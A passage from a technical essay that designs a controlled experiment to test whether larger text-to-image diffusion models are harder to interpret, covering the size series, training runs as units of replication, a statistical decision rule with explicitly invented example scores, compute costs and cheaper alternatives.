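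For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has joint attention but only 2 billion parameters, the first fit predicts a score of about 66 and the second about 71. Running the same procedure on that model would be an easy way to find out which fit is worse. But a score near 71 wouldn't show that joint attention was the cause, because rectified flow and the 16-channel grid would explain it just as well.

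## Designing a controlled experiment

Comparing six released models can't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in other ways. To isolate it, this experiment trains one design at five sizes, scores every model in the same way, and specifies in advance which results would support or refute the claim.

### The size series

The main series has image networks of 0.1, 0.32, 1, 3.2 and 10 billion parameters. All five use the same training images, captions, text encoder, autoencoder, resolution and training objective, and none gets distillation or preference tuning.

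The closest existing series of models comes from Luma AI. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained six joint-attention transformers, from 60 million to 2 billion parameters, on the same web images with the same frozen text encoder. It measured image quality and how well the models' internal activity supports classification, but not whether people can understand that activity.

Their larger models are deeper as well as wider, ranging from 19 blocks to 33. For this experiment it's better to change only the width, as Mei and colleagues did with their U-Nets and as *Chimera* (2026), a study of image and video generators, mainly did. Every model then has the same layers to compare, and superposition theory's predictions are about width. Chickering and colleagues' 118-million-parameter model has 22 blocks and a width of 512. Widening it to about 4,700 would give roughly 10 billion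 parameters.

The best learning rate usually changes with width, so using one rate for all sizes could make some models train worse. A scaling rule called μP adjusts the initial weights and the updates so that a rate tuned on small models also works for large ones. The rate doesn't have to be exact, since *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) found that several neighboring rates, spanning a factor of 1.7, worked about equally well at each size.

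Small components need to be controlled as carefully as large ones. In *i1*, a fully open study of text-to-image design from Princeton, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) enlarged the adapter that passes the text encoder's vectors to the image network. The model grew only from 0.89 to 0.91 billion parameters, but its score for rendering long texts rose from 0.211 to 0.414. If the adapter's design changed partway up a size series, its effect would look like an effect of size.

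They also found that models did about as well without the summary vector of the prompt. The series can therefore leave it out, so that the prompt can't influence the image through a path that attention maps don't show. One of their models, trained only on long captions, scored 0.17 on GenEval's short prompts but 0.73 after a language model had expanded them. The training captions should therefore vary in length, and the test prompts should stay within the same range.

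### Training length and checkpoints

Chickering and colleagues found that a given amount of training compute produces the best results at about 200 image tokens per parameter, where an image token is one position in the grid that the transformer reads. A 512-pixel picture has 1,024 tokens, so at this ratio the 10-billion-parameter model needs about 2 billion pictures, counting repeats.

Every model should train on the same 2 billion pictures. Otherwise the larger models would also have seen far more pictures, as in Chickering and colleagues' series, where the smallest model saw 23 million and the largest 770 million. Two billion is a hundred times what the smallest model needs, but small models take little compute to train, so the whole series would take only about 30% more compute than if each model stopped at its own optimum.

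Each run saves a checkpoint after 20 million, 63 million, 200 million, 630 million and 2 billion pictures. These are the points at which the five sizes, in order, reach 200 tokens per parameter. The checkpoints allow three comparisons:

- After the same pictures, using every model's last checkpoint. This is the main test, because it includes whatever size does by improving the pictures.
- After the same training per parameter, using the checkpoint at which each model reaches 200 tokens per parameter.
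- At the same image quality, using whichever checkpoints have matching scores.

The learning rate should stay constant. It is often lowered toward the end of training, which makes earlier checkpoints poor comparisons because they are unfinished models. The experiment also has to match quality run by run, because chance affects how quickly a model improves. Among the largest models Dufour and colleagues trained, the luckiest run took 1 million steps to reach the FID that the unluckiest reached after 2 million.

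### A smaller crossed set

A size trend might hold only for one architecture or one kind of training picture. To check, researchers train three variants of the 0.1- and 1-billion-parameter models, each with a single change:

- cross-attention instead of joint attention;
- a different collection of captioned pictures;
- 256-pixel pictures instead of 512-pixel ones.

Running each variant three times at each size takes 18 runs. Each run can stop at 200 million pictures, because the main series has checkpoints there for comparison.

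Zeng and colleagues also returned to one baseline before each new change. They trained cross-attention and joint-attention models at five matching widths, but models of the same width can differ in size. At the narrowest width, the cross-attention model had 0.89 billion parameters and the version with separate weights for text and image had 1.24 billion. The crossed set should therefore match parameter counts and let the widths differ.

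If scores vary by about 3 points between runs, as in the worked example below, this set can measure a variant's average effect to within about 4 points, but a difference between two size trends only to within about 7 points per tenfold increase in size. That is precise enough to detect a large confound but not a small one.

### One measure for each question

Researchers should name one main measure for each question before training starts, and treat any others as secondary. Otherwise they can try ten measures and report only the one that shows a trend.

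The Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features, calculated on 50,000 images, is a reasonable measure of image quality. Each model should use its own best guidance strength, since Chickering and colleagues found that the best strength is lower for larger models and for models trained longer. For prompt adherence, the experiment can use Soft-TIFA on prompts with three to ten elements, a range in which both small and large models can fail.

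To measure attribution, the researchers add noise to captioned photographs and block one word of the caption at a time. They then score, from 0 to 100, how well the word's attention map predicts where the network's estimate changes.

Colin and colleagues' pointing test is the best-developed option for features. It uses three features for each of its 559 pictures. In a pilot study, they found that testing more features stabilized a model's score more than repeating trials on the same features did. In a generator, a feature's importance could be measured by switching the feature off and recording the change in the noise estimate.

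The human trials would be cheap. Colin and colleagues paid participants $2.95 for a session of 10 to 13 minutes and got about 30 usable answers per person recruited. At those rates, testing fifteen models with 1,677 trials each would take roughly 830 people and cost about $2,400 before fees.

### Tuning, baselines and interventions

Every model gets the same tuning budget for each measuring method, for example 50 combinations of settings on 500 photographs that the final test doesn't use. The settings include the layer, the noise level, the treatment of special tokens, and the sparse autoencoder's dictionary size and sparsity. A good starting point is the middle layers at a fairly high noise level (t ≈ 0.7), where Chickering and colleagues' models held the most information about what a picture shows.

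The researchers should also score every model with the settings that work best for the 1-billion-parameter model. If the large models do badly with these settings but well with settings tuned for them, the method failed to transfer, and the models are no harder to interpret. A shared toolkit makes such comparisons easier. *DreamReader* (2026) collects existing methods for diffusion models in one framework, because most of them were written for a single architecture.

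Two baselines show how much of a score does not depend on what the model learned. One is a copy of each model with random weights. The other shuffles the prompts, so that the map for "cat" from one photograph is compared with the effect of blocking "cat" in another. If the shuffled maps still score well, the maps may just highlight the middle of the picture. The researchers have to choose in advance how to correct scores for these baselines, because the choice can change the ranking.

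Features also need a causal test. The researchers switch each feature on and off and ask people who haven't seen its name what changed in the picture. They adjust the feature's strength so that the picture changes by the same amount in every model. Shabalin and colleagues could steer Flux only with prompts related to the feature, so the test needs several related prompts and a few unrelated ones for each feature.

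### Why training runs are the units of replication

Suppose each model's attribution score is an average over 1,000 prompts. The 15,000 prompt scores from fifteen models are not independent observations, because each model's 1,000 scores come from the same trained network. If that network happens to be unusually easy to interpret, all of its scores will be affected. Averaging out this variation requires more training runs, because adding prompts only measures the same network again.

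Dufour and colleagues measured this kind of luck for FID. They used one recipe to train 25 networks that generate images from ImageNet categories rather than text prompts, then generated ten sets of images from each network. The standard deviation of FID was 0.44 between networks and 0.14 between sets from the same network. Larger models were no more repeatable. At all four sizes, the standard deviation between networks stayed at roughly 1–2% of the average FID from early in training to the end.

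A new run needs new starting weights, a new order of training pictures and new training noise. Changing only the starting weights reproduced 67% of the full spread between runs, and changing only the noise reproduced 77%. Continuing several runs from a shared checkpoint isn't enough either. Such runs in *NoiseRater* (2026) had a standard deviation of only 0.02 to 0.13 FID, which probably understates how much fully separate runs would differ. The sparse autoencoders also need retraining for each run.

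These figures are all for FID. Interpretability scores could vary more or less than FID between runs, so the researchers should measure their spread on the smallest model before deciding how many runs to do.

### The decision rule

All the scores in this example are invented. The model is a straight line,

score = a + b log₁₀(N) + error

where N is the number of parameters and b is the change in score for each tenfold increase in size. Measured from 1 billion parameters, the five sizes lie at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 on the log scale. Their squares add up to 2.5, or 7.5 with three runs at each size. If the scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of b is

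3 / √7.5 ≈ 1.1 points.

Fitting two numbers to fifteen runs leaves 13 degrees of freedom, which makes the 95% multiplier 2.16. The interval therefore extends about 2.4 points on either side of the estimate.

Suppose the researchers decide beforehand that losing 2 points per tenfold increase would be harmful. They then compare the whole interval with −2:

| Estimated change per tenfold | Interval | Verdict |
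|---|---|---|
| Below −4.4 | entirely below −2 | supports the claim |
| Between −4.4 and +0.4 | includes −2 | undecided |
| Above +0.4 | entirely above −2 | refutes the claim |

If the average scores from smallest to largest are 64, 62, 61, 59 and 56, the estimate is −3.8, with an interval from −6.2 to −1.4. The interval excludes zero, so the decline is statistically significant, but the verdict is undecided because the true loss could be as small as 1.4 points.

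Treating prompts as independent would have changed the conclusion. If scores on single prompts vary by 20 points, the 15,000 scores would seem to give an interval of only ±0.45. That interval would lie entirely below −2, so the researchers would wrongly announce support for the claim. Adding prompts would barely help the correct analysis, because with 1,000 per model already, even an unlimited number would reduce the 3-point scatter only to 2.93.

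This design is better at detecting harm than at ruling it out. If each tenfold increase in size lowered interpretability by 6 points, the experiment would support the claim about 93% of the time. If size had no effect, it would refute the claim only about 37% of the time and would usually be inconclusive. Doing ten runs instead of three at each of the two smallest sizes would narrow the interval to ±1.7 and raise the chance of refuting the claim when size has no effect to about 62%, using about 7% more compute.

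A straight-line fit can also miss a curve, and one like Olah's could produce a slope near zero. The average at each size has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the researchers should plot all five averages and not rely on the slope if they clearly form a curve.

Versions (a), (b) and (c) are judged separately, each by its own measure. Version (d), the tradeoff at a fixed size, needs models with an added interpretability constraint, like Madsen and colleagues' language models. An experiment on image generators could start with models of 0.1 and 1 billion parameters, with several constraint strengths at each size.

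### What the full experiment costs

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Three runs at each of the five sizes, with 2 trillion image tokens per run, would take 5.3 × 10²³ operations. Text tokens add perhaps a quarter to that. If an H100, a common data-center chip, does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the series takes about 460,000 H100-hours and costs a little over $1 million at an assumed $2.50 an hour. The three largest runs account for about two thirds of the total. The crossed set adds about 8,000 H100-hours, and measuring image quality at eight guidance strengths adds about 2,500.

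These estimates assume efficient code. One of Zeng and colleagues' 0.89-billion-parameter baselines took 31 hours on 64 of Google's TPU v6e chips. By the same formula, that run reached about an eighth of the assumed speed per chip. Their study used over 700,000 TPU-hours for more than 300 experiments, so an academic group has already run a study on this scale.

The good compromise that needs the least compute is to stop at 3.2 billion parameters and use some of the compute saved for repeat runs. Four sizes with six runs each would need about 90,000 H100-hours and give an interval of ±2.3 points, about as narrow as the full design's. The result would cover only a 32-fold range of model sizes, and any claim about larger models would be extrapolation.

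### Cheaper versions

**Released families.** Several open generators come in more than one size, so we can compare sizes without training any models, using only some compute for scoring. The benchmark *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) lists most of the generators in the table below, and Hu and colleagues tested Sana at three sizes. The last column assumes the same 3-point scatter.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | 95% interval, points per tenfold |
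|---|---|---|
| Sana | 0.6, 1.6, 4.8 | ±9 |
| Janus-Pro | 1, 7 | ±10 |
| Show-o2 | 1.5, 7 | ±12 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 4, 9 | ±24 |
| BLIP3o | 4, 8 | ±28 |
| All five combined | | ±5.6 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 also comes in Medium and Large versions. The combined figure assumes that size has the same effect in every family, which is doubtful because Janus-Pro generates an image piece by piece and has no timesteps. Nobody can check the 3-point scatter, because there is only one run at each size. Developers may also have changed the data or the text encoder between sizes. Even combined, these families could reveal only a very large effect.

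Researchers could instead compress one trained generator to several sizes. Zeng and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model would suit this because its weights, code and data are public. Training three copies at 1 billion parameters and three at 0.3 billion, with the original model as teacher and a tenth of the pictures used in a full run, would take about 2,500 H100-hours. The data and text encoder stay the same, but the small models inherit much of what the large one learned. The comparison would therefore show how compression affects interpretability, which may differ from the effect of training a small model from scratch. Because every copy descends from one network, the experiment has only one independent run, however many copies it includes.

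Dufour and colleagues trained ImageNet generators in four sizes, from about 33 to 675 million parameters. Training ten networks of each size for 400,000 steps would take about 1,400 H100-hours with efficient code and give an interval of about ±1.9 points. Dufour and colleagues already have 19 to 25 networks of each size, from a project that used about 100,000 H100-hours. Scoring the features of those 88 networks would narrow the interval to about ±1.3 points, which is more precise than the full experiment.

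These networks take a category such as "goldfish" instead of a prompt, so they can test version (c) but not (a) or (b). The largest is also smaller than Stable Diffusion 1.5's image network. Still, they are probably the best place to start, because testing them would show how much feature scores vary between runs before anyone pays for a 10-billion-parameter model.

### A checklist for other people's comparisons

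1. Which version of the claim does the comparison test, and what result would have counted against it?
2. What differs between the models besides size? Check the architecture, text encoder, pictures, captions, resolution, training objective and later tuning.
3. How wide is the range of sizes? A twofold range can reveal only an enormous effect.
4. How many separate training runs are there at each size? If there is only one, the error bars probably describe prompts or pictures.
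5. Do the models have equal training, equal compute or equal image quality? Each comparison asks something different.
6. Did the researchers tune the measuring method equally for every model, or use settings from an older one?
7. Did every model process the same pictures? If each made its own, look for what happened to the failures.
8. Are the guidance strength, noise level and attention grid comparable?
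9. What do random-weight models and shuffled prompts score?
10. Did anyone change a word or a feature and check the effect, or does the evidence stop at maps and labels?
11. If the finding is "no difference", does the interval exclude a harmful one?
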